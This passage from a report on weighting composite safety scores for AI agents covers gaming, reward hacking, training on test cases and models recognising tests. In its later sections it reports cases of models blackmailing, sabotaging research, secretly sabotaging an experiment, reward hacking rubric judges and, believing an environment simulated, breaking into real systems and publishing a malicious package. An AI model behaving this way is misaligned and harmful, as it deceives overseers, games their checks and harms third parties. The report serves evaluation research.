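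Munda and Nardo proposed a method that prevents compensation more strictly. For each pair of options, it adds up the weights of the signals on which each option does better, then finds the overall ranking that best fits these comparisons. A and B each win on one signal, so equal weights produce a tie, and any extra weight on destructive actions puts B first. The method ignores the size of each difference, so with that extra weight, an agent that was 0.01 points better on destructive actions would also win, no matter how many minor violations it committed.

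The rule for combining indicators can affect a ranking more than the weights do. The handbook ranks 23 countries on eight indicators of technology. Compared with an equally weighted sum, four other weighting methods moved countries by an average of 0.8 to 1.6 places. With the weights kept equal, Munda and Nardo's method moved them by an average of 1.7 places and the geometric mean by 3.0. South Korea ranked between second and sixth under the different weights, but fifth, ninth and sixteenth under the three rules, probably because it had very low figures for royalties and the internet. An evaluator who varies only the weights could therefore greatly overestimate how stable a ranking is.

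### The cost of depending on one signal

Averaging cancels some of the random error in the signals, while taking the minimum tends to select a signal that was measured too low. Suppose an agent's true score is 90 on each of eight signals, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. The average will be close to 90, with a standard deviation of 1.1, while the minimum will be about 85.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A second agent with a real weakness, whose true scores are 86 on one signal and 96 on the others, would have a measured minimum of about 86. The minimum would rate the two agents about equally, even though the first has no weakness.

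Vetoes on rare events are noisier still. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks and rejects any agent that takes a destructive action. An agent that does so in 1 percent of tasks will pass 37 percent of the time, and two such agents will get different verdicts nearly half the time. If the evaluator has ten such vetoes, an agent that triggers each one in only 0.1 percent of tasks will be rejected 63 percent of the time.

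*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) assigns agents to one of eight levels using a severity-weighted score and a set of minimum thresholds, some of them for safety. In a trial on 30 public code repositories, the thresholds, not the weights, determined the levels. Results stayed the same in 27 of 30 cases when the judge models rated the same evidence again, but in only 11 of 22 when they saw different evidence about the same software. The trial shows that missing evidence can change an agent's grade when a scheme uses thresholds. However, it used only code and documentation, and nearly every agent that received a level got the same one, so it provides little evidence of how well such thresholds separate agents in general.

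This noise is a reason to test the vetoed signal more thoroughly rather than return to a plain average, which is steadier partly because it includes signals unrelated to disasters. An evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks without a severe failure to show that B stays below the 0.1 percent limit in the table.

### Signals that change meaning

A weighted sum can also fail when one signal determines whether a higher value of another predicts a higher or lower value of the criterion. This violates Dawes's condition that each signal be "conditionally monotone" with the criterion, meaning that raising the signal must always move the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the other signals. The relationship need not be linear.

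Differences in capability can make an agent that is more willing to do harm score as safer than a more reluctant one. Wang and colleagues describe AgentHarm's safety score as 1 minus the share of a harmful task that the agent completes. Suppose that share equals the agent's willingness to do harm times its capability. A willing but weak agent, with values of 0.9 and 0.2, gets a safety score of 0.82. A more reluctant but stronger agent, with 0.3 and 0.9, gets 0.73. If better tools raised the weak agent's capability to 0.9, its safety score would drop to 0.19. No fixed weight on capability suits both agents, because more capability makes a reluctant agent more useful but a willing one more dangerous.

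An interaction term allows for this by adding the product of two signals to the score:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

Raising x₁ by one unit now changes the score by w₁ + w₃x₂, which switches sign when x₂ passes −w₁/w₃. A plain sum will usually rank the agents well enough if none of them is near that point, but the evaluator needs the product x₁x₂ if they fall on both sides of it. Eight signals have 28 possible products, far too many to fit on a dozen agents, so the evaluator should add only those there is a clear reason to include. Models that learn interactions from the data, such as neural networks, need even more agents.

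*Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests whether agents gradually give in to unsafe requests while working on files. An agent can resist every attack simply because it rarely changes a file, so the benchmark uses a hand-chosen interaction, multiplying success on harmless tasks by a measure of how selectively the agent avoids unsafe changes, which gives an agent that does nothing a score of zero. In AgentCanary, Li and colleagues score task utility separately from outcome safety because an agent can also stay safe by refusing a harmless task.

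A weighted sum also requires that the trade-off between any two signals not depend on the values of the others, which is stricter than requiring each signal to always move the score in the same direction. The handbook calls this stricter condition preference independence. Its example of a violation is acidifying pollutants, which together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, an AI agent's failure to ask for confirmation matters much more if the agent can delete files than if it can only read them.

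### Overriding the score

Meehl's example of the broken leg is the classic argument for overriding a formula, because an observer sometimes knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. For example, a reviewer may find in an agent's logs that it disabled its own backups, which the signals may not show. But Yu and Kuncel argued that people think they have found such a fact more often than they really have. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing neurosis and psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better than the formula.

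The best evidence on overrides comes from bail judges who see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

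Overrides that can only reject an agent are easier to defend. If deploying a destructive agent does 100 times as much harm as turning down a sound one, a rejection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a severe fault exceeds about 1 percent, so the policy can be worthwhile even if most rejections are mistaken. Reviewers must still do better than chance. If they reject agents at random, a stricter threshold on the score would reject just as many and choose them better, as long as the score has any validity. Dawes advised clinicians who trusted their own judgement to write down their predictions before they knew the outcomes, and evaluators could do the same for every override.

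## Which weights hold up when agents or developers try to raise their scores?

The results so far assume that the signals stay the same whatever weights the evaluator chooses. But when a score decides who gets a loan, a university place or a contract, people change their behaviour to raise it. To predict default, for example, lenders use the share of available credit that a consumer has used. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, points out that a consumer can lower this share by spreading the same spending over more cards, without becoming more likely to repay. If many consumers do so, the share predicts default less well, and the weight lenders fitted to older data becomes too high.

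This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version, a statistical regularity is liable to break down once someone uses it to control what people do. A composite safety score relies on each signal's validity, which justifies its weight, and on the correlation between signals, which makes the exact weights unimportant. Both regularities weaken when developers game one signal, raising it without improving the behaviour it is meant to indicate. Training a model on a signal can have the same effect even if no one intends to game it.

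### A model of gaming costs

Some signals are easier to game than others. A developer can easily raise a refusal rate by training on a benchmark's published prompts, but faking success on thousands of long, unpublished tasks would be much harder. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) accounts for such differences when choosing weights, and a simplified version of its model shows how.

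Suppose a developer can add an amount dᵢ to signal i, at a cost of cᵢdᵢ²/(2γ), without making its agent any safer. The coefficient cᵢ measures how hard the signal is to game, and γ measures the developer's gaming ability. If each point on the composite score is worth one unit to the developer, gaming signal i earns it wᵢdᵢ. It keeps going until the next small increase costs as much as it earns, which happens when dᵢ = γwᵢ/cᵢ. Multiplying each dᵢ by its weight and adding them up gives the total inflation of the score:

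γ(w₁²/c₁ + w₂²/c₂ + … + wₖ²/cₖ)

The weights are squared because a heavier weight encourages more gaming and also makes each gamed point count for more.

The weights that minimise inflation are proportional to the gaming costs, so they are equal only if the costs are equal. Moving a little weight from signal i to signal j changes the sum in brackets by 2wⱼ/cⱼ − 2wᵢ/cᵢ per unit moved. At the minimum, no such move can reduce the sum, so w/c must be the same for every signal. For two signals with costs of 1 and 9, the sum is 0.28 with equal weights, 0.10 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.81 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

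Inflation does not affect the ranking if every developer has the same gaming ability, because all the scores rise by the same amount. It can still push agents over a fixed threshold, such as a grade boundary. When abilities differ, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one agent would score 0.7 on both signals without gaming and another 0.5, but the second agent's developer has a gaming ability of 2 and the first agent's only 1. With equal weights, the published scores are 0.98 and 1.06, so the less safe agent ranks first. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, they are 0.80 and 0.70, which is the correct order.

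The evaluator wants scores that are predictive as well as hard to inflate, and a signal that is hard to game may predict little. The table assumes two uncorrelated, standardised signals. The easily gamed one has a validity of 0.5 and the other 0.3. Developers' abilities have a standard deviation of 2 and are unrelated to how safe their agents are.

| Weight on easily gamed signal | Weight on other signal | Inflation when γ is 1 | Validity without gaming | Validity with gaming |
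|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.41 | **0.58** | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.53 | **0.46** |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The second row uses the weights that regression on ungamed data would give. Gaming reduces that score's validity by a third, leaving it less valid than a score with equal weights. Weights proportional to how hard each predictor is to game lose almost no validity to gaming, but they largely ignore the better predictor. The best weights lie in between, at about 0.4 and 0.6.

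Equal weights do well here because the better predictor is the easier one to game. If the better predictor were harder to game, the regression weights would keep a validity of 0.52 under gaming, compared with 0.44 for equal weights. AgentCanary may be such a case, because an agent could raise its security awareness score by mentioning risks in every run, whereas its outcome safety score depends on whether the harm happened. Giving outcome safety three times the weight of security awareness, as Li and colleagues do in most tasks, would minimise inflation from these two scores if outcome safety were three times as hard to game.

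Gaming one signal can also lower another, and the full model of Björkegren and colleagues allows for this. For example, refusing more requests of every kind raises both the refusal rate and over-refusal. On U-SafeBench, the jailbreak that discouraged refusals lowered the average safety score by 12.4 points and raised helpfulness by 11.7, so a plain average of the two would have moved by less than half a point. A developer who made its model stricter would presumably gain just as little. With weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, the same change in strictness would raise the score by 7.6 points. The conflict between these two signals makes a ranking sensitive to its weights, but it also protects the score against this kind of gaming if the weights are nearly equal.

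### An attacker who can falsify one signal

Equal weights are easier to justify when the evaluator doesn't know which signal someone will game. Suppose an attacker can falsify any one signal, moving it from the bottom of its range to the top. If all signals have the same range, the attacker gains most by choosing the one with the largest weight. When k weights sum to 1, the largest is at least 1/k, and it equals 1/k only when all the weights are equal. With eight signals, equal weights limit the gain to 12.5 percent of the range, compared with 20 percent when four signals get 20 percent each and four get 5 percent.

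Equal weights also minimise the most an attacker can gain by falsifying several signals, because they minimise the sum of the largest few weights. To raise its score by 30 percent of the range, an agent would have to falsify two signals with the unequal weights and three with equal ones. However, if the evaluator knows that one signal is almost impossible to falsify, giving it more weight reduces the attacker's largest possible gain.

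Researchers in adversarial classification, where opponents alter a classifier's inputs, have tested the related idea of not relying too heavily on any one feature. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a linear classifier against an imaginary opponent who can delete up to K features from each example. The opponent deletes the features that contribute most to the right answer, and the method finds the weights that perform best under those deletions. Unlike equal weighting, the method still learns its weights from data, but it avoids giving any feature so much weight that losing it would be disastrous.

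Globerson and Roweis compared their method with a standard linear classifier, a support vector machine, on artificial data, handwritten digits and spam. The artificial data had 20 features, one much more informative than the rest. As the chance of deleting that feature increased, the standard classifier's error rate rose while their method's stayed roughly constant. For the digits, they trained on 50 images of each digit in 12 easily confused pairs, and their method lost less accuracy when they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images.

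The spam tests used a public collection of 4,601 emails and another 5,000 from one researcher's mailbox, with only 50 emails for training each time. On the public collection, the new method made fewer errors even when no words were deleted, perhaps because the standard classifier had overfitted such a small sample. On the researcher's emails, the new method did better until about 20 of the 185 terms were deleted. After that, neither method did better than always choosing the more common class.

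These results support spreading weight to protect against missing or broken signals more than against deliberate attack, because the digit and spam tests deleted features at random. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using separate examples with as many deletions as the test examples, but an evaluator would not know in advance how many signals developers will game. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) also proposed more even weights for linear classifiers, which force a spammer to change more words to get a message through.

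### When to underweight a signal that predicts well

Economists have asked how far an evaluator should discount a signal that people can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a single signal, which equals a person's honest level plus their gaming ability times the weight β that the evaluator gives it. In their main example, honest levels and gaming abilities are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Leaving aside average inflation, which the evaluator can subtract, the expected squared error in predicting the honest level is

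(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of responding too little to honest differences, and the second is the noise from gaming.

On ungamed data the best weight is 1, but once people respond to that weight, the error is also 1, the same as predicting the average for everyone. An evaluator who refits the weight until it stops changing ends up at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The weight with the lowest error after people respond is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. The evaluator has to keep the weight there even though people game less at 0.59 and regression on the new data would give 0.74, because raising the weight to 0.74 would bring the gaming back.

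With only one signal, every positive weight ranks people in the same order, so the weight affects the ranking only by changing how much people game the signal. The signal's correlation with the honest level is 0.71 when β is 1 and 0.86 when β is 0.59. To get a similar improvement in a ranking of AI agents, buyers would have to let less depend on the score, for instance by using it to draw up a shortlist rather than to pick the winner.

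Frankel and Kartik's advice reverses if the ability to raise a signal is valuable in itself. A student who prepares well for an entrance test, for instance, may also do well in later courses. In the example above, the best weight is higher than the refitted one if gaming ability gets more than about 38 percent of the weight in what the evaluator wants to predict. A high weight can also be right if it encourages people to really improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies strategic classification, in which people respond to a classifier in their own interest. They can game it, improve or do nothing. The paper finds that some people take a chance on gaming even though improvement would certainly get them accepted, because gaming takes less effort. Making a signal harder to game can therefore lead people to improve under the same incentive.

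Ball extends the analysis to several signals combined in one score. The best linear score underweights some signals to discourage gaming and overweights others to keep the score right on average. If the signals' errors are uncorrelated, a signal should be underweighted more when people differ more in their ability to game it. It should also be underweighted more when it predicts quality better, because a better predictor would otherwise get a heavier weight and attract more gaming. Inflation grows with the square of a weight, so the variance that unequal gaming adds to the scores grows with the weight's fourth power.

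Ball also shows that a decision-maker can predict better from the score alone than from all the signals. A buyer who sees every signal will put more weight on whichever ones look informative, and developers who expect this will game those signals. This is an argument for publishing only the total score, which buyers cannot reweight, but Ball's model leaves out the rare severe failures that a weighted sum can hide. It also assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, which may not hold if careless developers are the most willing to game.

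*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason to underweight a signal even if nobody fakes it. It argues that employers pay fixed wages, even when good measures of output exist and workers would respond strongly to incentive pay, because rewarding measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a safety team has ten weeks to divide between resisting prompt injection, which the score measures, and avoiding destructive mistakes, which it does not. If the benefit of each kind of work is the square root of the weeks spent on it, an even split gives a total benefit of about 4.5. Spending nine weeks on prompt injection makes the agent more resistant to it and raises the score, but lowers the total benefit to 4.0. The case for underweighting the measured signal is strongest when the unmeasured work is important and competes for the same time. It disappears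 if work on the measured signal also improves the unmeasured behaviour.

### A field experiment with public and secret weights

Björkegren and colleagues tested weights that account for gaming on 1,557 people in Kenya. An app modelled on those Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan recorded how participants used their phones, such as how many calls and texts they made. In some weeks the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change a single behaviour, to estimate how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. Outgoing calls were about 17 times as hard to manipulate as outgoing texts by this measure. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

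The app then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. It made similar offers for intelligence and overall phone activity. Some participants faced ordinary fitted weights, and others faced weights adjusted for how hard each behavior was to game. Some saw the weights, with a calculator showing what each change in phone use would earn them, while others saw only the offer. For income, the adjustment shrank the weight on outgoing calls only from 0.63 to 0.54, but shrank the weight on outgoing texts from −0.40 to −0.11. The table gives the typical prediction error across all three outcomes, in dollars.

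| Situation | Ordinary fitted weights | Weights adjusted for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for a high score | **3.70** | 3.75 |
| Reward, weights secret | 4.00 | **3.80** |
| Reward, weights public | 4.93 | **4.31** |

Publishing the ordinary weights raised the error by 23 percent compared with keeping them secret, while publishing the adjusted weights raised it by only 8 percent over the same baseline. When nobody had a reason to game the scores, using the adjusted weights added almost no error.

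The experiment is better evidence for the general approach than for the exact percentages. The results with public weights come from only 468 weekly observations, and the changes in people's behaviour were too noisy to measure precisely. The income formula was also weak to begin with, explaining about 2 percent of the variation in income on cross-validation. Neither group had equal weights, so the experiment did not test whether equal weights would have done as well as the adjusted ones.

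AI evaluators can't easily pay developers to game each signal in turn, but they could ask experts how hard each one is to game. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. The gaming costs implied by their predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low overall. Underestimating every cost by the same factor would not change weights set in proportion to costs. Experts may therefore be more useful for estimating gaming costs than for estimating importance, because even correct estimates of importance barely improved the rankings in Fan and colleagues' tests.

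### Secret weights

Keeping the weights secret helps most when they are vulnerable to gaming. In the model with costs of 1 and 9, suppose a developer does not know the weights and guesses that they are equal. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, inflation falls from 0.81 to 0.46. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, inflation is 0.10 whether the developer knows them or not. Weights proportional to gaming costs give every way of gaming the same return relative to its cost, so knowing them does not help a developer inflate the score further. Secrecy also doesn't help when the true weights are equal, because the developer's guess is then correct.

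Secret weights can also leak, and their protection is then lost suddenly. If the evaluator publishes the signals too, a developer could work out the weights from the scores of several versions of a model. Even if the weights stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are sensible or whether another set would reverse the ranking. In Ball's model, choosing weights at random is no substitute for secrecy, because random linear scores do no better than fixed ones. Hiding the test prompts would work better than hiding the weights, since it makes the signals themselves harder to game.

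### Refitted weights

Refitting the weights whenever developers start gaming a signal can make matters worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, of which the best predictor was also the easiest to game. Regression gave that predictor a weight of 3.04 and the others 0.06 and 0.12. Gaming then raised the average squared error from 0.27 to 3,961, whereas predicting the average for everyone would have given an error of about 10. One refit reduced the error to 626. Reducing it to 1.96 took about a thousand refits, each using all the data collected so far.

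Weights that allowed for gaming from the start gave an error of 1.94 without any refitting. They were 0.50, 0.54 and −0.10, so the predictor that had dominated the regression now had slightly less weight than one that had barely counted in it. This result depended on knowing the gaming costs. When the researchers assumed double the true costs and ignored interactions between behaviours, the error was 10.8, no better than predicting the average. Two refits then reduced it to 2.5, so refitting can work well from a good starting point.

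When each refit used only the latest data, the weights in the simulation alternated between high and low and never settled. Frankel and Kartik's model explains why. If gaming abilities vary r times as much as honest levels, a refit after using the weight β gives a new weight of

1 / (1 + r²β²)

A heavy weight encourages gaming, so the next refit reduces it. People then stop gaming, the signal looks trustworthy again, and the following refit restores the heavy weight. If r is 3, the weight eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. Each time it returns to 0.87, the prediction error is more than five times what it would be if the evaluator ignored the signal. The best fixed weight is one-third.

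Competition makes it harder to commit to such a weight. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses out to banks that use it fully, so the market tends towards the refitted weight. Buyers of AI agents face similar pressure when each chooses its own weights for published signals. An evaluator whose score many of them use can commit to a lower weight on their behalf.

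Fixed weights can also become outdated, as spam filters do when spammers change their tactics. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when its accuracy may be falling and retrains itself only then, without new labels from people. On data from blogs, this greatly reduced the number of retrainings. Safety evaluators have even more reason to refit rarely, because they have few labelled agents and each refit adds sampling error. Replacing the test prompts behind an affected signal is often a more practical response to gaming than changing the signal's weight, since new prompts make gaming harder again and need no outcome data.

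## What happens to safety scores when AI models are trained on the signals or recognise the tests?

New test prompts make a signal harder to game, but a safety score can mislead even when nobody is trying to game it. Developers often train models on rewards that resemble the marks in a safety test, which raises the signal whether or not the model's wider behaviour improves. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently than it would in ordinary use. Training usually distorts only one signal, so an evaluator can lower that signal's weight or replace it. Recognising a test can shift every signal at once, and in that case no choice of weights helps.

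### How a learned reward stops working

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of training heavily against such a model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

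Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original's. If the language model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best, the gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly over-optimisation sets in. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, βd becomes β log d and the decline is slower. Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the gold score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same rise and fall also occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

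A likely cause of the fall is that training moves the model towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where the reward model's errors are larger. Ordinary measurement error cannot explain the fall. If a signal is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, an agent that gains one standard deviation on the signal gains r standard deviations in true quality on average, where r is the signal's validity. That average gain is smaller than it looks but never negative.

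Predicting incidents well across today's agents does not make a composite score a safe target for training the next ones, because the correlation may not hold after training. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as a case where a stand-in reward correlates with the true reward for a reference model, but the correlation breaks down under optimisation. Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that reward models' benchmark results correlate only weakly with the performance of the models trained against them.

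### Composite rewards

When the reward is a weighted sum, the best weights depend on how long training lasts. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured true quality by averaging other automatic measures, not human ratings. Training on either reward alone first raised true quality, then lowered it.

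The best combination of the two rewards differed from the turning points found for each one separately, and aiming for the combined optimum gave better results. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards, which is plausible because when two rewards rise together, raising one can push the other past its useful range. However, they studied only one pair of rewards, so the experiment cannot show how the turning points move as the correlation changes.

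Their remedy was to change the weights during training. The weight on each reward grows while that reward is below its turning point and shrinks, or becomes negative, once it is above. The changing weights beat the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and held up better when training lasted three times as long. But finding the turning points requires some access to true quality, which evaluators of AI agents seldom have. Without it, an evaluator could still cap a signal, for instance by giving no credit for raising a refusal rate above 99 percent, but someone would have to judge where to set the cap.

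### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now also train models against rubrics, as Loye and colleagues did in RUBAS. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marks as satisfied.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions and on science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge each time. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three of these models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both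 judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A typical error was crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. After a model was trained with the stronger judge in medicine, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

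Changing the weights after training would not have exposed the decline, because the rubric hardly measured what had got worse. About 90 percent of its weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and about 9 percent for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. With equal weight on the two groups, the trained model would still gain about 6 points. It would lose points only if more than 88 percent of the weight went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Training with other weights might have produced a better model, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

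*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling the rubric criteria during training. An eight-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics for 600 steps, and a judge stronger than the one used in training marked its answers to a separate set of medical questions. With fixed weights, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The table gives the results in percent, and its last column is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected.

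| Treatment of the criteria during training | Stronger judge's score at its peak | Average over steps 400 to 600 | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| About 30% left out at random at each step | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| About 50% left out at random at each step | **31.5** | **30.1** | **37.2** |
| More weight on criteria that separate the answers | 31.0 | 27.0 | 42.2 |

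The method in the last row gives a criterion more weight when the model's answers to the same prompt get different verdicts on it. It ended up below fixed weights, perhaps because the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the model is learning to exploit. These weights adapt to the data but aren't fitted to a measure of true quality, so the result is only weak evidence about learned weights in the usual sense. The comparison also uses only one training run per method.

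Leaving criteria out at random makes it risky for a model to rely on a single criterion, though it does not change the criteria's relative weights on average. Suppose an answer leads the average answer by 6 points, and each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out. If one criterion supplies the whole lead, the lead is 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3 with a standard deviation of 3. If six criteria supply one point each, the average is still 3, but the standard deviation is only 1.2. The model therefore gets a steadier reward for being better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It resembles the argument for weighting signals equally when an attacker can falsify one of them and nobody knows which.

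Leaving out criteria at random protects less when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting, leaving out half at random removes all three only one time in eight. Leaving out similar criteria together gave better results at every model size. None of these methods stopped the decline completely. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with fixed weights and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out.

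### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in safety testing. Its three tests tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation.

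Training a model on example answers in which the assistant resisted misbehaving, in cases like those in the test, lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, lowered the test rate about as much and produced the best audit results. Two models can therefore get nearly the same test score for very different reasons, and only one of them may be safer outside the test.

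The same gap appeared in a released model. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic scenarios resembling the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

A signal like this can move an agent far up the ranking in a composite. Suppose five standardised signals have equal weights and correlate at 0.3 with one another, and misbehaviour rates on the trained test have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across agents. Cutting an agent's rate from 22 to 1 percent raises that signal by three standard deviations and the average of the five by 0.6. If scores are normally distributed, an average agent would move to about the 82nd percentile, even if it behaved no better anywhere else.

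Weights fitted to older agents would not prevent this, because the test may have predicted wider misbehaviour quite well before anyone trained on it, and the fitted weight would reflect that. A different problem appears if every developer trains on the test. All the rates bunch near zero, and standardising stretches the small differences that remain, many of them due to chance, until they count as much as the large differences did before.

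The other four signals still work, so the evaluator can drop the affected one or replace it with an unfamiliar test of the same behaviour. But the evaluator can't tell which signal to replace from the rate of misbehaviour alone, because a low rate looks the same whether the developer trained the model on similar cases or improved it more broadly. The evaluator also needs to know what was in the training data.

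### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make this rarer in two ways. Researchers rewrote the scenarios with more concrete names, places and background, and a classifier made the auditor model revise implausible messages before sending them. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced such statements by a median of 47.3 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the classifier alone and 21.7 percent for the rewritten scenarios alone.

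For most of the ten models tested, rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar. This could mean that awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Much of the stated awareness remained, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unstated awareness. The more realistic scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. Missing them would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour and could hide an increase caused by lower awareness.

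Some cues are part of the test itself. A scenario may have to give a model unusual authority or access to secrets to measure what it does with them. Removing such details would make the test more realistic but also change what it measures.

Test awareness can distort a ranking when some models recognise tests more often than others. Statements that the model was being tested appeared much more often in output from recent Claude models than in output from Gemini 3 Pro. If this awareness makes a model more careful, a comparison would favour the Claude models for a reason unrelated to their behaviour in ordinary use. If awareness raised every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same.

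Awareness of being tested may not always make a model look safer. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a simulated AI company and asked each to help run an experiment it had previously objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of the 20 runs, including 7 of the 12 where it wrote this and 4 of the 8 where it did not. These numbers are too small to show whether awareness made sabotage more or less likely.

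A model that concludes its environment is simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. What a model writes about being tested therefore does not reliably predict how it will act once it no longer doubts that the environment is real.

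Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness, but its audits before release did not show that it was this severe. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The replication supports ranking them above Mythos 5 for safety, but it cannot show how often they would act this way on a real network.

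### Why agreement between signals is no protection

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The same idea works for awareness. Let tᵢ be an agent's behaviour in ordinary use on signal i, and let A be the amount by which awareness raises all its signals. If the weights sum to 1 and random noise is left aside, the composite is

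S = w₁(t₁ + A) + … + wₖ(tₖ + A) = w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ + A

The total includes all of A, whatever the weights are. A also makes the signals correlate, because an agent with a large A looks good on all of them.

The table shows how misleading this can be. It assumes that the agents' real behaviours and A each have a variance of 1 and are all uncorrelated with one another, so every pair of measured signals correlates at 0.5. The unequal weights give half the signals four times the weight of the other half, so c is 0.6.

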